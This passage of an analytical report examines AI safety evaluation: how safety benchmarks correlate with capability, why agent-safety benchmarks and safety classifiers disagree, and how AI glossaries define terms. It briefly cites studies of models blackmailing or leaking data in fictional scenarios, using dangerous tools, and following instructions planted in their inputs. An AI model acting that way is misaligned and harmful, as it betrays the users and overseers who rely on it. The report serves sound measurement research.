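Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, but model B has a much better Brier score. Ren and colleagues still consider the Brier score useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, where accuracy stays roughly the same.

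### What a correlation with capability can show

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate with general capability and the computing power used in training. They want developers of new benchmarks to report this correlation, and companies to stop citing highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of safety. BBQ, a test for social bias, includes questions with clear context only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues also advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow, rather than those that larger models will solve anyway.

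This is sensible advice about where to spend research money, but it is weaker as an account of what safety is. If a larger model makes fewer drug-dosing errors in a hospital, patients are safer, even though nobody did any safety research. Ren and colleagues define AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general capability, which would exclude this improvement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, the prevention of harm, would include any project aimed at reducing such errors.

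A high correlation also doesn't prove that two tests measure the same property. Among cars built between 1960 and today, top speed and crash-test results would probably rise together, because engineers improved both. The crash test would still measure something that a speedometer doesn't. To find out whether the two properties can vary independently, someone would have to compare the crash-test results of cars with similar top speeds, or fit airbags to one car and test it again.

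A low correlation with capability is even weaker evidence in a test's favour, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. If a developer scored models by tossing a coin, the scores would have almost no correlation with capability. CrowS-Pairs also has a low correlation, even though it defines stereotypes loosely.

Scores on the weaponization risk benchmark correlate negatively with capability because it tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that would be useful for building weapons or attacking computers, and counts correct answers against the model. A correlation of −0.88 is what one would expect from a knowledge test with its sign reversed. The benchmark fails the discriminant check about as badly as QuALITY does, because it tracks capability nearly as closely. But a company can't use it to pass off a bigger model as a safer one, which is why Ren and colleagues consider it resistant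 to safetywashing. The result also counts against the assumption that greater capability makes AI safer overall.

Alignment is the largest area Ren and colleagues criticize, and they argue that progress on its benchmarks is mostly progress in capability. Their two alignment benchmarks measure which answers people prefer, as judged by people or by an AI standing in for them. People prefer competent answers, so the high correlations between scores on these benchmarks and capability are unsurprising. The correlations don't bear on alignment in Christiano's sense, which excludes ability.

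Twenty-six models are also too few to estimate a benchmark's correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.40 among 26 independent models is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same company resemble one another. TruthfulQA and QuALITY are far from the cutoff, but the true correlations for AdvGLUE++ (measured at 0.46) and Discrim-Eval (0.33) could easily be on the other side.

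### Capability or size

Another objection is that the capability score may largely reflect model size. In a group of people ranging from toddlers to adults, results in running, vocabulary and arithmetic would rise together, and their first principal component would largely reflect age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that model size affects benchmark scores in the same way. Ren and colleagues' results fit this argument, because their correlations with training compute are nearly the same as those with capability. TruthfulQA, for example, has a correlation of 0.83 with training compute and 0.81 with capability.

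Kearns compares two existing methods with a new one:

| Method | How it explains a benchmark score | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factor model, from psychology | A few hidden abilities plus measurement error | Ignores size, so the main "ability" turns out to be mostly size |
| Observational scaling law, from computer science | Principal components of other benchmark scores | Ignores measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the benchmarks it has seen |
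| Structured capabilities model, from Kearns | Size influences hidden abilities, which determine the score, with some measurement error | |

Kearns fitted all three to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open models, using the individual tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard set. The structured model did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that penalize extra parameters, and it no longer produced a dominant factor that was a proxy for model size. It also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling law did.

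This work suggests a better discriminant check, in which researchers could test whether a safety score still correlates with a particular ability, such as reading comprehension, among models of the same size. The work concerns reasoning and language tasks, so it doesn't show which safety benchmarks are valid.

### Results from newer models

Ren and colleagues tested models including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind the models of 2026. None of the later studies discussed here repeats their whole procedure, but several correlate a safety measure with capability.

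*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how often models reach for dangerous tools when they have the chance, and compares the results with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, combined two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into a capability score for models from 2024 and 2025, then added about 20 more models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten frontier models in ten languages. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models were safer:

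| Source | Safety measure | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PropensityBench* | Avoiding dangerous tools | Not limited to one developer | About 0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | Resisting jailbreaks | 21 | 0.08 |
| Same, larger panel | Resisting jailbreaks | 41 | 0.34 |
| Same, original panel | Not blackmailing or leaking in fictional scenarios | 21 | −0.44 |
| Same, larger panel | Not blackmailing or leaking in fictional scenarios | 40 | −0.16 |
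| *XL-SafetyBench* | Resisting attacks | 10, each in 10 languages | 0.47 |

The last correlation fell to 0.03 after the researchers removed the averages for each model and each language. Some models, and some languages, had better averages on both knowledge and safety, which had raised the correlation. General knowledge of a language therefore doesn't explain by itself why a model is easier to attack in it.

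These links are mostly weaker than the ones that led Ren and colleagues to call a benchmark a capability test. That is partly because the newer studies measure behaviour, which had low or negative correlations with capability in 2024 as well. They don't test whether TruthfulQA or ETHICS still tracks capability. Wang and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks.

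A company can also raise a safety score without changing its model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but only because the companies' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The highest score a model earned by its own behaviour was 0.89. A customer who uses the filtered service may care only about the combined result, but a researcher who correlates these scores with capability would be comparing some companies' models with other companies' filters.

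### Agent-safety benchmarks compared with each other

Wang and colleagues also ran the convergent check, on benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. R-Judge asks a model to read records of agents at work and identify the unsafe ones. InjecAgent plants instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. All 18 models in the comparison got a score from every benchmark, with 1 as the safest possible. Four of them show how little the orders match:

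| Model | R-Judge: share of harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: resistance to planted instructions | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it can't complete the tasks.

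Wang and colleagues point out that such disagreement doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, because they test different behaviours. It would be a mistake, though, to use one of them as the overall safety score when choosing a model. AgentHarm did agree with a set of jailbreak prompts that also measures compliance with harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.72 among 19 models after adjustment for capability, although the plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Tests of roughly the same behaviour therefore agreed, while the label "agent safety" covered several different behaviours.

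The scoring rule can matter as much as the task. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. F1 also correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of harmless records recognised correlated at only 0.16. A researcher could therefore use the same answers to argue that R-Judge is a capability test or that it isn't, depending on which score they chose.

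Correlations from small panels of models can also be misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks and found no agreement among the benchmarks' rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10, while four random rankings would average 0.25.

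That result needs checking before anyone relies on it. Two of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test resistance to planted instructions, so their results should agree. Yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were recorded as falling for every attack on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. One possible explanation is that the AgentDojo scores are reversed. Li and colleagues treat them as real vulnerability because the models ranked similarly across most of its simulated workplaces, but reversed scores would also rank them similarly. Among the 11 models with complete results, Grok 4.20 is the safest on AgentDojo and the least safe on the other three benchmarks. If the AgentDojo scores were reversed, it would be the least safe on all four. InjecAgent adds little to the comparison in any case, since ten of the 12 models tied at zero.

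### Harm categories that don't match

Safety datasets categorize harm in different ways. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) counts at least ten non-equivalent schemes, from a simple offensive-or-not label to hierarchies with 12 kinds of hazard. To compare the datasets, the researchers had to map every scheme to six categories of their own, and they describe each mapping as a judgement, not a measurement. One Hausa dataset has a single label for offensive text that covers both hate speech and harassment, so they recorded that label under both.

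*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merges nine datasets into 15 categories. One step combines "violence and physical harm" with "violence, aiding and abetting". In ISO's terms this is an inexact match, because someone can aid and abet a nonviolent crime such as tax fraud. The researchers expected such mismatches and relabelled the whole collection. Three AI models labelled each item independently, and human annotators decided when the models disagreed on whether an item was unsafe or which categories applied.

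*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found that developers used "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "sexual content" interchangeably in datasets for image generators. A photograph of a severed hand is unsuitable for most offices but isn't sexual, so two developers could label it differently. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who work in trust and safety use different terms and frameworks for harm than people who work in responsible AI, which makes it harder for the two groups to share tools.

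### Safety classifiers on the same answers

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies use classifiers to filter chatbots, and benchmark developers use them to score answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave three of them the same answers from five open models. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

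Correcting for chance agreement matters because in many tests, most answers are harmless. In *MUSE* (2026), a classifier called WildGuard and an AI judge agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 answers, but kappa was only 0.65. If each calls about 2.5% of answers harmful, they will agree about 95% of the time by chance.

Among Indira Saravanan and Fraser's classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66. Google's ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two. The overall shares of answers marked unsafe were fairly close, but they hid large differences between topics:

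| Topic of the request | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The row on fraud probably reflects different definitions. ShieldGemma checked four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit text, and none is about fraud. The row on chemical weapons is harder to explain, since all three classifiers should flag help with making such weapons. ShieldGemma may define dangerous content more broadly, or it may flag harmless answers that contain alarming words.

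Agreement can be much higher on a narrower question. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) used WildGuard and Llama Guard to classify whether models had refused or complied with harmful requests. The two classifiers agreed on 93% of 200 answers, with a kappa of 0.84. This may be because refusal is easier to recognise than harm, but the answers also came from a different set of prompts.

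In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, most of them hateful, built by combining fixed phrases with the names of 125 groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Some of the widest gaps were on positive sentences. Those about "alt-right members" averaged 0.96 with Mistral's service and 0 with GPT-4o. Mistral's service seems to treat the mention of certain groups as a sign of hate speech, while GPT-4o bases its score on what the sentence says about them.

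### Separating definitions from error

Fasching and Lelkes believe the gaps reflect different ideas of unacceptable speech. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they gave the systems no definition, to see which one each would apply. The comparison of classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* has the same limitation, as does Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of benchmark scorers. Other studies help identify the causes by varying the definition or holding it constant.

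Changing a definition can change the correct label for the same text. *CoPE* (2025) describes a model that labels text according to whatever policy a user supplies, and that was trained on the same texts under slightly different policies. If a policy on hate speech stops protecting one group, an insult to that group changes from a violation to permitted speech, so a classifier that correctly follows both versions of the policy will give the insult opposite labels.

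Models still make errors when the definition stays the same. *Safety-Flag* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped only the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, the swap reduced the share of harmless items that Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged from 26% to 4%, but raised the share of harmful items it missed from 6% to 46%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard also failed to apply a definition it was given. When researchers gave it the rules of the social network Bluesky, it often missed insults that the rules explicitly covered.

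Tests that share a definition can disagree without either being wrong, because the definition is vague. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three frontier models applied the same long, detailed definition and still disagreed 191 times. The researchers read a sample of these cases and judged most to be ambiguous. In those, each model had cited a different but real provision of the definition, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, made plainer mistakes, such as flagging text because it took fictional characters for real targets. In 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6, Nano was the one that flagged the text.

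Human labels disagree for the same mixture of reasons. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of annotators. Some misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote. Others met a question the policy didn't settle, such as whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a harmful request. Clearer instructions would fix the misunderstanding, but fixing the gap requires amending the policy. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes many of its classifier's apparent errors to doubtful reference labels. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), human raters agreed with one another 75% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time, so agreement with people isn't a perfect standard either.

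None of these studies measures how much of the disagreement between safety classifiers comes from definitions and how much from error. An experiment could measure this by having every classifier judge the same answers under every definition. If two classifiers disagreed on 20% of answers under their own definitions and on 8% under a shared one, the different definitions would account for about 12 percentage points of the disagreement. Experts could then sort the remaining disagreements into mistakes and borderline cases. The method would work only for classifiers that follow the definition they are given, which would exclude Llama Guard if it treated other policies as it treated Bluesky's.

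## Shared glossaries and the case against fixing definitions

Two classifiers can share a definition only if someone has written one that both developers accept. Several groups have tried to write shared definitions for AI as a whole. In December 2023, a NIST official told a conference that it was difficult but really important to get everyone to understand terms such as "bias" in the same way (Defense One, *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development*, 2023). The glossaries differ most in how their editors handle disagreement among experts. Some editors print every definition, while others choose one or leave the term out.

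### Several definitions or one

*The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes how NIST built a glossary of 511 terms from standards, journal articles, textbooks and journalism. Each term can have up to five definitions, with further columns for legal definitions, synonyms, related terms and notes. The glossary is meant to make readers aware of a word's various meanings, not to declare one of them correct.

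The glossary has at least two definitions for 218 of the terms and one for the other 293. A single definition doesn't mean that people agree about a term, because the compilers may have found only one, and when they found none, they sometimes used the definition of a similar term. According to NIST's *Glossary*, the page that hosts the spreadsheet, the glossary is a beta version and NIST is still working on how to show the relationships between terms.

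The EU and the United States had to agree on a single text. Their experts compiled the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, whose first edition defines 65 terms. It prints the EU's definition, the American one and the final one side by side, so readers can see how the experts settled each disagreement:

| Term | EU definition | US definition | Final definition |
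|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents in machine learning | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment | The American one |
| Reliability | Behaving as expected, even with new inputs | Closeness of first estimates to later ones | The European one |
| Robustness | Technical robustness, and taking account of the social setting | Maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances | Both combined |
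| Adversarial machine learning | An input designed to make a model err | The design of algorithms that resist attacks, and the study of attackers | Both combined |
| Harm; risk; misuse | | | None; "pending" |

Combining definitions can hide an ambiguity. In the last pair the experts combined, the Europeans had defined an attack, while the Americans had defined a field of study. In the second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council kept the field of study and dropped the sentence about inputs. It also separated "bias", meaning any difference in how a system treats groups, from "harmful bias", and referred readers from one entry to the other.

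The final definition of safety has a different fault. It is a rule that "AI systems should not, under defined conditions, lead to" a state that endangers people, property or the environment. A rule can't replace the word "safety" in "the hospital checked the chatbot's safety". The experts left the definition unchanged in the second edition.

The glossary's first edition left out 41 terms because legislators or other officials were still defining them. The second edition added four of these, including "AI system" and "training data", but not "harm" or "risk". The glossary therefore defines safety but not the two concepts that engineers use to explain it.

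Before the second edition, the experts invited comments for four weeks and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. But the lack of comments is weak evidence of agreement, because someone who cares about the definition of "discrimination" may never read the entry for "scalability".

### The international standard and its amendments

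ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the text of ISO/IEC 22989, gives each concept one definition. If a word has two senses, each can have its own entry. For example, "artificial intelligence" is labelled as a discipline, and "AI system" has a separate entry. The draft thesaurus record for "AI safety" made the same division between a field and a property.

The first amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), applies this division to generative AI, which the draft defines as research and development. Under that definition, "the firm uses generative AI to write letters" fails the substitution test, and a careful writer would have to write "a generative AI system" instead. Few people outside the committee are likely to make this distinction in ordinary speech.

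The draft also describes AI alignment, though only in its explanatory text, as the endeavour of ensuring that the use and outcomes of AI are "aligned with the values and expectations of humans". This description is circular and doesn't specify which humans. The draft calls "safety alignment" a subset of alignment, consisting of safeguards within the system and its use. This is compatible with classing alignment research under AI safety, though it seems to reverse that order, because the draft's subset is only one kind of alignment work, while AI safety is a whole field.

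Voting on the draft closed in November 2025. According to a committee resolution reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the target publication date was October 26, 2026, but the listing for the European version gives March 2027. Work on a second amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, began in October 2025, according to its listing, which does not give a subject.

ISO/IEC 22989 is the only one of these vocabularies that binds anyone directly. The European standards bodies adopted it without changes in 2023, which obliged the national standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The obligation doesn't extend to companies, researchers or legislators. Even in Europe, a product can be an AI system under the standard but not under the law. The standard defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts for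 objectives set by humans. A tool that forecasts a price by averaging earlier prices fits that definition, but the European Commission's guidelines exclude it from the AI Act.

### Maas's review and the machine-readable vocabularies

In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, such as "frontier AI" and "transformative AI". He groups the definitions by whether they describe the system's form, the route to building it, its effects on society or its dangerous abilities, and does not try to choose between them.

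Maas argues that the best definition depends on its purpose. Researchers building AI need to know which techniques belong to their field. People who study AI's effects need a definition that includes the companies and workers around the system, while regulators need one that identifies what a law covers. He mostly leaves out terms for desirable kinds of AI, including "aligned" and "trustworthy" AI, so his review is more useful for understanding the purposes of definitions than for understanding those two terms.

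Other researchers write vocabularies for software to read, called ontologies. An ontology lists concepts, each with its own web address, and names the relations between them. The AI Risk Ontology, which Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan Pandit and Dave Lewis introduced in 2022, links an AI system to its risks, their sources, their consequences and the measures that control them. These links are more precise than a thesaurus's "related term", so a program can follow them to find, for example, every risk without a control. The ontology draws on both the AI Act and ISO 31000, which define risk differently, so a single entry for "risk" can't match both.

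The Data Privacy Vocabulary comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that develops web standards. It arranges many of its concepts in hierarchies and has an extension for AI. Like other work by W3C community groups, it is not a W3C standard, and nobody has to use it.

| Vocabulary | Definitions per term | Notes and relations | Who maintains it | Who must use it |
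|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's glossary | Up to five, plus legal ones | Notes, synonyms and related terms | NIST | Nobody |
| EU-US list | One | Five subject groups; a few cross-references | A joint group of experts | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | One per concept | Notes; numbered links between entries | ISO/IEC's AI committee | National standards bodies in 34 countries must adopt it |
| Maas's review | One or several | Four categories | Nobody; it describes the debate at one time | Nobody |
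| AI Risk Ontology | One per concept | Named relations | Its researchers | Nobody |
| Data Privacy Vocabulary, AI extension | One per concept | Hierarchies and other relations | A W3C community group | Nobody |

### "Trustworthy AI" in three glossaries

Comparing definitions of one term across these vocabularies shows how far a reader can apply one vocabulary's definition when reading another. The comparison takes NIST's definition from the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary*, which uses NIST's definitions unless it notes otherwise. This definition lists the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's risk framework, from validity and reliability to fairness.

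The EU-US list includes the same seven characteristics and adds that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Its second edition also bases trustworthy AI on human rights and democratic values. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system need only verifiably meet its stakeholders' expectations to be trustworthy.

| Entries compared | Match | Cases that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and North Carolina | Exact | None; the state copied the definition |
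| NIST and the EU-US list, for AI systems | Partial; the EU-US concept is narrower | A face recognition system has all seven characteristics, but police use it unlawfully |
| NIST and ISO/IEC 22989 | Inexact | A joke generator meets everyone's expectations but can't explain its jokes; a translation program has all seven characteristics but fails to work offline, as its buyers expected |
| EU-US list and ISO/IEC 22989 | Inexact | The same joke generator; the same translation program, if it is also lawful and ethical |

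The partial match holds only for AI systems. The EU-US entry also applies "trustworthy" to the processes and people involved in making and using a system, which the NIST definition doesn't mention. When these are included, each concept covers something the other leaves out, so the match is inexact.

The ISO/IEC 22989 and EU-US definitions of robustness only partially match. ISO/IEC 22989 requires a system to maintain its performance under "any" circumstances, while the technical part of the EU-US definition requires this only under "a variety of" circumstances. A system that met the ISO/IEC requirement would also meet the EU-US one, but the reverse is not guaranteed. The EU-US entry also includes robustness "from a social perspective", which has no equivalent in the ISO/IEC definition. A supplier who cites one definition to a customer using the other should therefore explain the difference.

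### Ranking the need for a taxonomy

In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, placed a standard taxonomy ninth on a list of the ten most cost-effective projects in AI security. The project would clarify "AI security" and its relationship to terms such as trustworthiness, control and alignment. They produced the ranking in five steps:

1. They interviewed five experts and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects.
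2. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society added to the list at a workshop and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5.
3. The researchers converted the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them.
4. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
5. Two researchers searched for existing work on each project and counted the efforts they found.

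They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The taxonomy scored 0.51. Its raw score was the tenth highest, but the list omits a higher-scoring auditing project that also appears among the most important projects. The taxonomy's average importance was 15.20, 17th among the 20 projects with published scores. It reached the list because the experts expected it to take little effort or because few others were working on it, rather than for its importance.

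The conversion in the third step gives a rating of 5 enormous weight. The published average and standard deviation for the taxonomy fit only one set of ratings: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. Four of the 14 participants evidently did not rate it. The average is:

(100 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 15.2

If the person who gave a 5 had given a 4, the average would have been 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness about 0.21. The taxonomy would then have dropped out of the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgments.

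The ranking is therefore evidence that some experts consider unclear terms worth fixing if the work takes few resources. It doesn't show that a taxonomy would prevent misunderstandings, because nobody tested one. The experts also judged the taxonomy as a contribution to AI security, so the ranking is weak evidence of its value in other areas, such as fairness research.

### Evidence that glossaries change practice

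Other organisations do reuse the glossaries. North Carolina's officials rely on NIST's glossary for most of their definitions. HITRUST, which certifies information security, also takes many of the AI definitions in its *Glossary additions* from NIST's glossary, usually word for word but sometimes with changes to suit its own programme. Standards committees also cite ISO/IEC 22989. For example, ISO/IEC's draft on testing neural networks cites it for the definition of robustness.

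This is evidence of copying, but it doesn't show that a company tested its product differently or that two officials who used to disagree now agree. Copying can even undo what NIST intended. If an editor copies only one of NIST's several definitions, readers of the new glossary won't know that other meanings exist.

Legislators and international bodies can also shape a shared glossary. For the second edition of the EU-US list, the experts waited for the legislators to decide, then took their definition of a deepfake from the AI Act and their definition of an AI system from the OECD.

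Newer glossaries suggest that the general ones don't meet every need. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026), published three years after NIST's, says that doctors, engineers and compliance staff still had no shared terminology specific to healthcare. That may be right, but a hospital's software supplier now has one more set of definitions to compare.

There is even less evidence that a shared glossary improves agreement between raters. None of these glossaries comes with a comparison of people who used it and people who didn't. Gekker and colleagues suggest that someone test whether definitions improve understanding. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give two groups of raters the same 200 chatbot answers, provide only one group with the glossary, and compare agreement within each group. They would also need to check the ratings against experts'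 considered judgment, because a bad definition can make everyone agree on the wrong answer.

### Arguments against fixing the terms

One argument for leaving terms broad is that it lets people who would otherwise split up cooperate. Someone who worries about extinction and someone who worries about driverless cars can both support "AI safety" and share a conference, a funder or a government institute. Similarly, the EU and US could publish their joint list while they were still making laws partly because they left "harm" and "risk" undefined.

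However, a coalition that depends on a word's ambiguity can split when it has to spend money. A funder that sets aside $10 million for "safety" must eventually choose between research on driverless cars and research on extinction. The members may then feel misled, especially if each had assumed the word meant their own project. A broad term works better as the name of an alliance whose members know they disagree. This is a reason to keep "AI safety" as the name of a field, but it doesn't justify using "safe" without explanation on a test report.

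Defining a term early can also make a mistake hard to correct. Maas recounts that in the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" using a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers became faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. Maas calls this governance misspecification, where a term stands in for what legislators want to control but later stops matching it. Choosing a term early is risky because people don't yet understand the technology, but waiting is also risky because the technology may become hard to change.

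A definition can also lock in one group's priorities. Suppose a research funder adopted the EU-US definition of safety as its scope. A project on preventing explosions would qualify, but one on biased lending would not, since a rejected applicant's life, health and property are usually not in danger. If the funder used the European experts' original definition instead, its scope would include accidents but exclude deliberate misuse. Neither scope would be based on evidence about which problem does more damage. In a study that Maas cites, the definition of "AI research" affected how people judged which countries or laboratories were ahead.

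Gekker and colleagues want a taxonomy but share some of this concern, warning that premature standardisation can suppress "valuable diversity in approaches and thinking". They advise editors to separate misunderstandings, which a clearer definition can resolve, from real disagreements, which editors should record and explain.

Researchers may also ignore a fixed definition. A scientist who uses "alignment" in a new sense faces no penalty as long as reviewers understand the paper. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with AI glossaries, but it did happen to the librarians' standard definition of "thesaurus". A definition that half the field ignores can be worse than none, because readers may wrongly assume an author is using the official meaning.

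### When one meaning is worth enforcing

Aviation shows that fixed terms can work. In 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife after a misunderstanding over whether one of them had permission to take off, and 583 people died. Controllers now say "take-off" only when they give or cancel that permission, and use "departure" in every other case. The rule works because pilots and controllers all train for the job, exchange short messages, and have no time to ask what a word means.

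A few uses of AI terms require a shared definition. Hospital engineers who might have to shut a system down need a single meaning for "incident", and so do companies with 72 hours to report one. Legislators also have to define the terms that determine who must obey a law, though they have good reasons to leave some others open. Most research papers, benchmarks and product descriptions don't need shared definitions, because their readers have time to check what a term means and their authors often have good reasons to use it in different senses.

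For those documents, publishers and buyers could require each author to state which sense of a term they are using, instead of imposing the same sense on everyone. The CDAO, the US defence department's AI office, already defines terms by context in its own glossary. It defines an "agent" in general as a program that acts for a person or organisation. In reinforcement learning, an agent is the model that learns, and in work on language models, it is a program that uses a language model to plan tasks and operate tools. An author can remove the ambiguity by writing "agent, in the reinforcement learning sense".

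A longer statement could borrow the parts of a thesaurus record. The supplier of the invented clinic's message classifier might write:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term | Robustness |
| Sense in this document | The share of urgent messages the classifier finds falls by no more than 5 percentage points in background noise |
| Excludes | Austrian German; deliberate attacks |
| Nearest published entry | ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 edition |
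| Match | Partial; this sense is broader, because a system can meet it and still fail in other circumstances |
| Last changed | March 2027 |

The clinic could see at once that the claim doesn't cover its Austrian callers. The supplier wouldn't need to persuade a committee to adopt its definition, and a competitor could use a different definition as long as it filled in the same form. If the form also gave each sense a web address, as the ontologies do, software could find every document that used that sense.

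The requirement would have to be easy to check. If authors were told to "define your terms", people would probably disagree over what counts as a definition, as Bean and colleagues' reviewers did. But an editor can see whether an author has filled in a field called "excludes".

Authors could still fill in the form badly. "Robustness: the system performs well in difficult conditions" gives a sense but leaves "well" and "difficult" vague. Journalists and salespeople may also repeat the word without the statement, so the most important exclusion should appear next to the claim, as in "robust to background noise, not tested on dialects". Somebody would still have to map the different senses to one another before a reader could compare two products. That work takes time, but it is easier when the authors have recorded what they meant, because an indexer doesn't have to guess.
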